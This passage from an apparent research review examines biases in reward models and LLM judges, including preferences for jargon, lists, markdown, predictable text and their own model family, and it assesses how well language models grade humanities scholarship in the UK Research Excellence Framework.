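Skew is how often the evaluator picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. If people prefer lists in 90% of pairs, an evaluator that matches them will also have a skew of 90%, so the target isn't a fixed 50%.

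### More jargon than people wanted

The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. The models' rate is close to the even split expected of a fair evaluator if the two versions are equally good. If people's choices are the standard, however, the models greatly over-reward jargon. There isn't much sign of a penalty for jargon by either standard.

The models also disagreed with people about which jargon-filled answers were better. The models chose the jargon-filled answer in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%, so they had to disagree on at least 26.6% of pairs. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%. The measured disagreement, or miscalibration, was above 50%. The models' choices on these pairs were therefore no guide to people's choices, as they would have been if the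 models had shared people's sense of when jargon is acceptable and were merely more tolerant of it.

Length and vagueness also matter for the humanities because a rewrite into critical theory could easily add both. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models also preferred the vague version, which touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them, in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with the researchers' own ratings in more than half of those pairs. Layout may explain part of the vagueness result, because in the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose.

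The three LLM judges departed from people most on length and vagueness, so over-rewarding jargon may be mainly a problem of these reward models.

For each of the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in that feature between two answers with the choice between them. Averaged across features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. Averaging obscures differences between features, since people disliked jargon and padding but liked lists.

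### What the training data can explain

The most obvious possible cause is the training data that all four reward models shared. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from that data. When only one of the two answers was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into rewards. A model that had to predict the choices from the feature alone would add log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, for a list and 0.18 for jargon. Skew counts all wins equally, whatever the margin, so even a bonus of 0.18 would win every pair whose two versions were otherwise equal. A modest imbalance in the data can therefore become a lopsided preference. This fits the result for lists well, since the reward models chose them in 89.5% of pairs.

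It fits jargon less well. A model that gave jargon even a small bonus should have chosen the jargon versions in well over half of the pairs, unless something else about them lowered their scores. They may have been harder to follow or badly suited to a casual question.

The raters in the experiment also disliked jargon much more than the annotators of the training data had. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. In ordinary answers, jargon also tends to come with other things, quite possibly including expert knowledge. A reward model that learned to associate the two would over-reward jargon in answers that lacked the knowledge.

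### Whether theoretical vocabulary gets the same treatment

A reward model may score medical terms highly because they add information. In the exercise example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, "adipocyte lipolysis" names a mechanism, the breakdown of fat, that the plain sentence leaves out. "Reification" means treating a relation between people as if it were a thing. It also condenses an explanation into one word, but an evaluator can reward that explanation only if the evaluator recognises it.

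Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether such features can make a bad answer beat a good one. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then added a feature to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one. The features included attractive formatting and concreteness, meaning specific details such as numbers and complex terminology. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

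| Evaluator | Verdicts spoiled by formatting | Verdicts spoiled by details and terminology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.2% | 1.4% |
| Skywork reward model v0.2 (Llama, 8B) | 46.8% | 18.3% |
| Skywork reward model V2 (Llama, 8B) | 20.4% | 7.9% |

The stronger judges rarely prefer a worse text because of its terminology. The Skywork v0.2 model in the table is one of the four reward models in the jargon experiment, and its successor made fewer than half as many of these errors. Reward models may therefore be over-rewarding jargon less as training data improve, although no one seems to have repeated the jargon experiment on newer models.

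These percentages probably understate the problem, because the test left out any pair that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues had that model check each new pair to make sure the rewriting hadn't reversed which answer was better, and they kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human verdict.

The only evidence on abstract wording is older. *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) reports an experiment on pseudo-profound statements, which string together impressive words without a clear meaning. People gave them an average of 2.56 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, and the language models rated them higher. Worked examples in the prompt lowered the models' ratings, but most of the models still failed to recognise the statements as shallow. If current judges share this weakness, they might score empty theoretical prose too high. That would make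 them worse at telling good arguments from bad in a humanities register, without producing a low average score.

Fancy wording doesn't always raise scores, either. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports on an LLM-based scoring system for assessments in which polished writing isn't supposed to earn marks. Answers with short words and simple sentences generally scored about as well as answers with complex ones. A system designed for a narrow purpose may be easier to keep neutral than a general judge with a one-line prompt.

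Together, these experiments make it unlikely that evaluators mark an argument down merely because it uses specialised words. They do not rule out that evaluators reward the vocabulary of medicine or engineering but not that of critical theory, in which case the humanities text would lose in a direct comparison without being penalised.

### Lists and headings against paragraphs

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models' strongest preference was for lists, but people also shared this preference more than any other. Their raters chose the structured version about as often as the models did. In *Judging the Judges*, by contrast, the two human annotators preferred formatted answers only 57% of the time.

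Some of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. A majority vote exaggerates any preference the raters share. If each of three raters independently preferred lists 80% of the time, the majority would prefer them in about 90% of pairs. The materials also differed. A prompt that asks GPT-4o for a more structured answer may improve the order of the points as well as adding bullets. The appendix also leaves it unclear how plain the plain versions were, because the prompt it prints for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, probably by mistake.

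The human figure in *Judging the Judges* is not very reliable. It comes from 30 pairs, one of the two annotators was the researcher, and the annotators agreed on only 53% of them. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Even if the true figure were 70%, it would be below the rates of the four judges with the strongest preference for formatting, though only slightly below the fourth's.

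The evidence on judges is stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in both plain prose and markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which cancels out any preference for the first answer. The style-bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, with ties allowed. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

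These averages conceal large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
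| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Each cell covers only ten questions, so small differences mean little. But Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for factual questions and had no overall preference in creative writing, so its preference for markdown seems to depend on the kind of text. An essay about AI risk doesn't clearly belong to any of the five subjects. A judge would probably mark it down for lacking headings if it treated the essay as an answer to a factual question, but might not if it treated it as literary prose.

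Formatting also matters with real answers. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter answer and that answer was no more heavily formatted than its rival. Five reward models agreed with people on 20.3% to 50.7% of them. The researchers selected these pairs because the usual cues favor the answer people rejected, so the figures don't measure the models' general accuracy. But they suggest that length and formatting often outweigh whatever made people prefer the plainer answer.

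A humanities argument in continuous paragraphs would therefore tend to lose to a technical report with headings, at least with the judges tested here. But a technical argument in continuous paragraphs would face the same penalty, and a critical theorist could avoid much of it by adding headings. Turning an argument into a list, however, can remove the words that show how one claim depends on another, and Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that lists can fail to convey arguments that benefit from prose.

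### What retraining and editing can fix

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which means training them on altered copies of existing examples. For jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer contained any and had GPT-4o add some to the losing answer only. They then trained the models further on 750 of these altered pairs, along with 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the mixture realistic.

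Jargon skew fell by about 26 points, to near the human rate, and miscalibration fell by 17.1 points. The same treatment reduced miscalibration on vagueness by 22.8 points and on length by 3.4, though the change for length is within the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The treatment appeared to increase miscalibration for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both rises could be chance, because their 95% intervals include zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises to overcorrection. They say the original models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so further training against these features left the models choosing both less often than people do.

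The method risks overcorrection because the added jargon always appears in the losing answer. The examples teach a model that jargon is bad, but not when it is useful. This is consistent with the results after retraining, when the models still disagreed with people on at least a third of the jargon pairs. A model that chose jargon at the new, lower rate but picked the pairs at random would disagree on about 34%. The retraining seems to have corrected how often the models chose jargon, but there is little evidence that it taught them where people find it appropriate.

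A model that always rejected the jargon version would score even better on this measure, disagreeing with people on only 20.9% of pairs. Minimising miscalibration against a panel of non-specialists can therefore favour a model that discounts specialised words indiscriminately. If a developer applied the same method to theoretical vocabulary, the new reward model could discount critical theory even if the original hadn't.

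Other researchers have edited reward models without retraining them. Liu and colleagues work on the last step, where a reward model multiplies its internal representation of a text, h, by a list of weights, w, to get the score. They estimate a direction c in the representation that goes with an attribute such as length, and subtract part of the weights along it:

w′ = w − λ · (w·c / c·c) · c

With λ = 1, moving the representation along c no longer changes the score. The researchers chose λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary comparisons dropped by no more than a set amount. Combining several such edits raised agreement with people on the 1,000 difficult comparisons by an average of 18 points. For RM-Mistral-7B, agreement rose from 20.3% to 56.1%.

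In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier in the model. They had a language model produce 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with markdown and one without. They then looked for internal features that consistently responded to the markdown and switched off the ten strongest. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where style favours the wrong answer.

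Most of the features that responded to markdown were in the second to fourth layers of the network (the researchers count from zero), where a model handles surface patterns. This probably helps explain why removing them did so little damage. A humanities register would be harder to remove because its vocabulary and sentence structure carry part of the argument, and Sun and colleagues describe form and content as increasingly intertwined in later layers. An edit that stopped a reward model from responding to the style of critical theory could also stop it from responding to some of the theory's claims.

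### Whether judges that reason are steadier

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, a prompt that required step-by-step analysis reduced the style bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49. This was the most consistent improvement among the methods tested, but the judges still strongly preferred markdown.

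Adding a scoring rubric and swapping the order of the answers raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. A developer who tracked only the agreement rate would have missed the increase in bias.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, testing the same small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off. They added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers, such as a claim that most people preferred one of them, and checked whether the model's verdict stayed the same. For the 4-billion-parameter model, consistency averaged about 91% with reasoning and 85% without. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without. They didn't test jargon, formatting or register.

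The evidence that reasoning helps judges resist bias is weaker for formatting. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning does help, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Yet Kimi-K2-Instruct, which isn't on their list of reasoning models, lost fewer verdicts to formatting than any of the three. The four models come from different companies, so many things besides reasoning could explain the differences between them.

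*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models resisted misleading cues better than ordinary models on factual questions, but this advantage did not clearly carry over to matters of preference. A judge can't work out the correct answer to whether competition makes AI dangerous and then check an argument against it. The reasoning models also gave extra credit after phrases that imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think". A personal essay in which the writer hesitates and reconsiders might benefit from this, although the penalty that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found for hedged papers suggests the opposite.

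All the judges in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and some of their faults have since faded. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These judges hardly ever changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which had been a problem with earlier models. The tests didn't cover jargon or markdown, so they don't show whether the newer judges still favor lists.

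Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges but were more biased. They were most sensitive to emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

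This penalty for a way of writing is much larger than any in the research on jargon. The answers were solutions to mathematics and science problems, where anger or fear is out of place, so an essay might be penalized less. But someone writing about AI risk for the public is more likely to express alarm than the writer of a technical report, and a funder who used one of these cheap models to sort thousands of submissions could reject a sound argument for its tone.

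## Predictable wording and the data judges learn from

Dialect, jargon and layout all change how easily a language model can predict a text. Reward models and judges both start as language models, which developers pretrain to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing. An evaluator might therefore score a text higher partly because the underlying model gives its wording a high probability. If so, a single mechanism could explain several separate biases, and any way of writing that is rare in the training text would be at a disadvantage. Experiments on English answers give this idea some support, but an experiment on 23 languages found the reverse.

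### Measuring how predictable a text is

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | everything before it))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Two invented examples show how word choice affects perplexity, with each word counted as one token. A model might give the words of "Competition shortens safety testing" the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, the fourth root of that is about 0.25, and the perplexity is 1/0.25, or about 4. If the words of "Competition disciplines the laboratories" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.001, 0.5 and 0.04, the perplexity is about 22, mostly because "disciplines" is so improbable.

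The result depends on the model and on the preceding text. The same model would assign "disciplines" a much higher probability after several pages about Michel Foucault, the philosopher who analysed discipline as a form of power.

### Why judges favour their own answers

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports an early sign that GPT-4 prefers predictable text. Summaries that got top marks from GPT-4 had lower perplexity, on average, than those that got top marks from experts. GPT-4 also tended to rate a summary lower when its source document was hard to predict, although it was grading only the summary. The experts' ratings showed no such link.

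*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses perplexity to explain why judges favour their own answers even when nobody tells them which ones are theirs. The study drew on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations and visitors' votes on the answers. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. That difference of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference among the eight models tested.

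Good answers may also be easier to predict, so a judge that favours predictable answers isn't necessarily biased. Wataoka and colleagues therefore sorted the answer pairs by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of six models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested afterwards. When the perplexity difference was similar, whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference for four of the six. They conclude that self-preference is fundamentally a preference for familiar text.

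The explanation is untested for GPT-4, which favoured its own answers most, because the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity aren't available for it. And oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that strongly favoured predictable text, slightly undervalued its own answers, even though they were more predictable to it than other models' answers.

### What predictability leaves unexplained

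A better test holds the answer fixed and changes the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models from 2024. No judge saw its own answers, but some saw answers from a larger or smaller model in the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the possible points (one for a win, half for a tie), while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%. Averaged over the four families, answers scored 6.7 percentage points higher with a judge from their own family. Since all the judges saw the same answers, quality can't explain this difference.

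Same-family answers were also much more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality and length, the effect of family fell by 61%. They present this as a description, not proof of a cause. They measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer, so a fuller measure might explain more of the effect. But related models may also share habits, such as hedging or using lists, that make text predictable but that judges favor for other reasons. Their measure of stylistic similarity would not have detected these habits.

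Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that some self-preference remains when answers are similarly predictable. They asked judges whether answers met specific criteria, such as whether a program passes a test, and counted how often judges wrongly passed a failing answer. Among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable, nine open models wrongly passed their own failing answers 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models on programming tasks, but only 1.03 times as often on medical conversations. If predictability fully explained self-preference, both ratios should be close to 1.

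Whether a judge recognised its own work made a clearer difference. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. But a quarter of all answers is a broad band, and a judge's own answers may still have been the most predictable ones within it.

The link is weaker again across languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges favoured English. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. This judge leaned towards English over Chinese even when the difference in perplexity was the same. Knowing the language improved predictions of its choices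 most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also found that judges' accuracy fell more outside English for the humanities and social sciences than for science and mathematics. They suggest that scientific questions contain more information that stays the same in every language. Translation leaves an equation unchanged but may blur a distinction between two concepts, and the same could happen when an argument is rewritten in another register.

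### The 23-language study

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators gave higher scores to answers in languages with little training text. If evaluators simply rewarded predictable text, those answers should score lower. Four reward models and four LLM judges scored the same answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81.

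A single cut-off then produces very different acceptance rates across languages. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model accepted 23% of the English answers in the safety tests and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 33.4 percentage points across the four reward models and four sets of tests.

The disagreement with *Fairness or Fluency?* may come partly from the format, since one experiment scored answers individually and the other compared them side by side. The choice of answers probably matters too. Zhou, Resck and colleagues took them from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and scored only the worse ones for the main comparison. *MM-Eval* (2024) reports that evaluators overrate poor answers in languages with little training text but underrate good ones. Scoring only poor answers would therefore reveal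 the overrating but not the underrating.

This would mean the models are worse at telling good answers from bad, even though the result looks like a gap in score levels. Other figures in the 23-language study fit that reading. Scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian. The reward models usually still ranked the better answer first, but URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B did so for 97% of the English chat pairs and only 56% of the Hebrew ones. If critical theory is as unfamiliar to a judge as a less common language, the judge might score weak arguments in critical theory too high and strong ones too low.

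Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest instead that an evaluator gives higher scores in an unfamiliar language because it has no firm standard there. To test this, they summed the surprise of all the tokens in an answer (−Σ log p) rather than averaging it. Tokenizers split text in less common languages into more tokens, so averaging can hide how hard a text is. Languages with higher total surprise did get higher scores, while surprise per token hardly varied.

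Some of these figures look wrong, though. For English, the reported surprise per token under a Llama 3.1 model is 33.5, but pure guessing among that model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 11.8. The explanation still has some support from a measure that doesn't use token probabilities. Two judges gave higher scores in languages where their repeated verdicts disagreed more.

Registers differ within a language, so the results within each language are more relevant to humanities prose. The table shows the number of languages, out of 23, in which answers with higher total surprise scored significantly higher or lower.

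| Reward model | Chat | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 3 higher | 23 higher | 23 higher | 2 higher, 1 lower |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1 higher | 3 lower | 23 higher | 2 higher |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 7 lower | 16 lower | 19 higher | 16 higher |
| URM-LLaMA-8B | 16 lower | 23 lower | 8 higher | 23 higher |

The direction depends on the model and the task. Total surprise also grows with length, so some of these results may reflect a preference for longer or shorter answers. At most, the table suggests that two Llama-based reward models give lower scores to surprising answers in conversation but not in reasoning tasks. An essay on AI risk could resemble either kind of task.

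### Values that survive from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that preference training often doesn't replace what a model absorbed from its pretraining text. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, with 54 prompts, including the question about the greatest thing ever that Yang also used. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were small to medium (d between 0.40 and 0.43) and reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

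The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, even before any preference training. To compare two models word by word, Christian and colleagues used this score, where p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 50% in Llama scores 0.48. A word with probabilities of 0.0001% and 0.0005% has the same ratio but scores almost zero, because both models are very unlikely to produce it. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

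Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and both still differed from Qwen, a Chinese family of models. Two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

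This is good evidence that expectations from pretraining can affect a reward model's scores, but the experiment used one-word answers and measured values, not register. It also suggests how a test of register could be misread. If the critical-theory version of an argument mentions solidarity and the technical version mentions capability, a Gemma-based model may favour one and a Llama-based model the other because of the values those words express rather than the register.

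### How predictable is humanities prose?

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published comparison of perplexity between critical theory and technical reports, so it isn't known which register models find easier to predict. Famous theoretical texts are probably easy to predict, because the internet is full of quotations, summaries and lecture notes about them, and a model may have memorised some passages almost word for word. An essay that applies Marx's account of wage labour to the training of chatbots has far fewer precedents. In any field, stock phrases would make a derivative essay easier to predict than an original one. A judge that favours predictable text could therefore prefer conventional theory to new theory without penalising the humanities as a whole.

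An experiment on fiction shows how hard this is to test. *What is Good?* (2026) compared passages by canonical authors with new passages in the same styles but with different characters and subjects. The imitations didn't reliably score as high as the originals. A model may have recognised the originals, but they were also better written, as the paper acknowledges.

Preferences may also differ between judges. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models score 73,489 articles in the health and life sciences, and found that Gemma 3 27B was relatively more generous than GPT-OSS-120B to articles on machine learning. We would expect such differences if each judge favoured what its training had made familiar, but Thelwall didn't measure perplexity.

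Researchers could miss a penalty on humanities writing if they use a language model to produce their test texts. Wataoka and colleagues found that every model they measured predicted its own answers better than other models' answers. If a language model rewrites a technical argument as critical theory, the result will probably be more predictable to that model and related models than an essay by a critical theorist. A judge from the same model family might therefore score the rewrite well but still mark down the theorist's essay.

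### Who supplies the preferences

People who rate answers could correct or strengthen a bias from pretraining, depending on what they like to read. The slight lean towards jargon in the Skywork data shows that even a small habit among raters can matter. The same searches turned up no survey of what such raters had studied, so the share with humanities training is unknown.

Awuni and colleagues report that their raters were three graduate-level researchers in language technology, who labelled 400 pairs of answers. The study excluded one rater under quality rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs (66.5%, kappa 0.48). The study used these shared verdicts to check that the family effect wasn't just a difference in quality. That is reasonable for general chatbot answers, but in a test of register, raters from a technical field might prefer technical prose, and a statistical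 control based on their verdicts would then count that preference as quality. Hiring philosophers wouldn't produce a single humanities standard either, since even two people from the same field disagreed on a third of the pairs.

### A result that would refute the mechanism

Suppose a judge scores technical versions of arguments 0.7 points higher than equally good humanities versions. Predictability is a plausible cause if the gap disappears when both versions in a pair have the same perplexity for that judge, but not if the gap stays at 0.7. A fall of 61%, as in the study of model families, would leave about 0.27 points to explain, and it would still be unclear whether predictability caused the other 0.43 points or was only correlated with them.

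Matching humanities texts to technical reports by predictability may select only the most conventional humanities texts. Researchers can avoid this problem by having two open models score the same set of essays, then checking whether each model gives relatively higher marks to the essays it predicts better than the other model does. Because both models score the same essays, differences in essay quality can't produce this pattern.

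## How well language models grade humanities scholarship

Experts have already graded a great deal of published research, so it offers a test of language models' grading that chatbot answers can't. The largest set of grades comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a periodic national assessment that helps decide how the UK divides research funding among its universities. Panels of academics rate each article or book for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading). The 2021 round covered 185,594 pieces of work in 34 fields. In most fields, language models given the same criteria rank articles in roughly the same order as the experts, but the match is weakest in the arts and humanities.

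### A test across 34 fields

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. Thelwall and Yaghi took up to 200 journal articles from each field and had GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, score each article 30 times from its title and abstract. They then averaged each article's scores.

The REF destroyed the marks for individual articles before it published its results, so Thelwall and Yaghi used the submitting department's average mark instead. To make this as informative as possible, they took half of the articles from the highest-scoring departments in the field, which averaged about 3.5 stars, and half from the lowest-scoring, which averaged about 2.5. They measured how well the model's scores followed these averages using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when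 they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. With 200 articles, the margin of error around a correlation near zero is about 0.14, so the last two figures are both compatible with no relationship. Of the four broad groups of fields, the arts and humanities had the weakest correlations overall. Among the social sciences, correlations tended to be lowest in the fields closest to the humanities.

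Averaging over more scorings usually raised the correlation, as expected if averaging removes random noise. In some humanities fields, however, the correlation fell, which suggests that the model ranked those articles consistently but in an order that had little to do with the standing of their departments.

GPT-4o-mini's average scores for History and Theology were noticeably higher than the human averages, and in most other humanities fields they were similar. Its problem in the humanities therefore seems to be telling good work from bad, rather than scoring all work too low.

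Humanities articles could still be at a disadvantage when they compete directly with science articles. GPT-4o-mini also scored the health and natural sciences higher than humans did, so a biology article would have an advantage over a philosophy article that humans had rated equally, even though the model hadn't marked philosophy down. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that the model may favor the definiteness of quantitative research, particularly when assigning the top score.

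### How much a departmental average can reveal

Good departments also submit some weaker articles, which limits how high these correlations can go. Let g be the model's score for an article, q the experts' lost score for it, and D the departmental average. If the model's score depends on the department only through the quality of the article, and the relationships are roughly linear, then:

corr(g, D) = corr(g, q) × corr(q, D)

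If q and D correlate at 0.4 in some field, even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with D at only 0.4. A model whose scores correlated with D at 0.2 would then have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' scores.

Thelwall and Yaghi estimated this ceiling for each field by drawing random marks from the range that each department had received. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was below the ceiling in every field except archaeology, English and classics, where it was slightly above, within the margin of error. A low correlation in English or classics could therefore mean that the departments were hard to tell apart rather than that the model graded badly. That explanation doesn't work for philosophy, where the correlation was below the ceiling.

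The use of abstracts is a more likely explanation for the weak result in philosophy. An abstract can state a philosophical thesis but has little room for the argument, which is what experts judge. The sample also left out books and chapters, which may be the best work that many humanities departments submit. A test that used whole books might show that the model grades the humanities better or worse than these figures suggest.

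In several sciences, however, the correlations came so close to the ceiling that Thelwall and Yaghi find them implausible. The REF publishes departmental results online, so the model could in principle have learned them, although it would have had to match each abstract to its department. Thelwall and Yaghi also suggest that stronger departments may write more ambitious abstracts. If so, a model that gives ambitious abstracts higher scores would appear to recognise quality. Such scoring would fit the penalty for hedged papers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found, and it may help explain the result in clinical medicine, where authors have reason to be cautious because doctors may act on what they write.

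The high correlation in psychology may not show that the model can judge quality, because a model that always scored laboratory science above interview research would also have done well in this sample. The top-scoring department was at Imperial College London, and its articles were mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regeneration in rodents. Articles from the lower-scoring departments included one on psychotherapists' experiences of working remotely during the pandemic. The same bias would lower the correlation in a field whose best departments do interpretive work.

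Average scores also differ between fields in a much larger sample that has no human marks. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score 117,650 articles from 26 fields once each. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics had the highest averages, and veterinary science had the lowest. Articles with longer abstracts tended to score higher in all 26 fields, though this may be because better journals allow longer abstracts. Thelwall and Kurt also gave the model different REF guidelines for different groups of fields, so the instructions could explain some of the gap between the humanities and the sciences in such data.

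Thelwall and Kurt recommend adjusting scores for field and year, for instance by comparing each article with the average for its own field. This would remove differences in average score between fields, but it wouldn't make a model better at distinguishing stronger articles from weaker ones within a field. If a model's ranking of philosophy articles is close to random, subtracting the philosophy average from each score doesn't change the ranking.

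### Whole documents and newer models

Departments also submit statements to the REF about their research environment, covering staff, funding, facilities and collaborations. These make a cleaner test in one respect, because the REF publishes each department's environment marks, so researchers don't need a proxy for them. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, had GPT-4o-mini score 1,872 complete statements five times each. Its scores had a correlation with the experts' scores of 0.63 in the arts and humanities and 0.71 in medicine and the life sciences.

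The humanities still came last, but by a much smaller margin than for articles. One possible reason is that environment statements are administrative prose in every field. A philosophy department describes its doctoral students and grants in much the same register as an engineering department, so the model doesn't have to follow a philosophical argument. The switch from stand-in marks to actual ones could also explain the improvement.

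The rank correlation varied widely among humanities fields. It was 0.76 in theology, close to the 0.79 in sociology, but only 0.47 in philosophy and 0.38 in modern languages and linguistics. Classics showed no significant relationship, though it had only 17 statements. These results don't suggest a single effect across the humanities, since theology and philosophy both rely on interpreting texts and arguments, yet the model agreed with the experts far more in theology.

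Kousha and colleagues tried a newer model in only one field on the humanities side, a mixed group that includes cultural and media studies and library science. On that field's 58 statements, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini. In clinical medicine, however, GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts no better than GPT-4o-mini had.

GPT-5 may also mark humanities departments down for low research income. In its comments on all 29 statements that it scored at 3.5 or below, it gave research income as a reason for withholding the top mark. It described £1.1 million at one department as modest for a unit of that size. Humanities research usually needs less money than laboratory science, and Kousha and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model allowed for this. If it didn't, an excellent department that needs little funding would lose marks because of its field, whatever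 the style of its statement.

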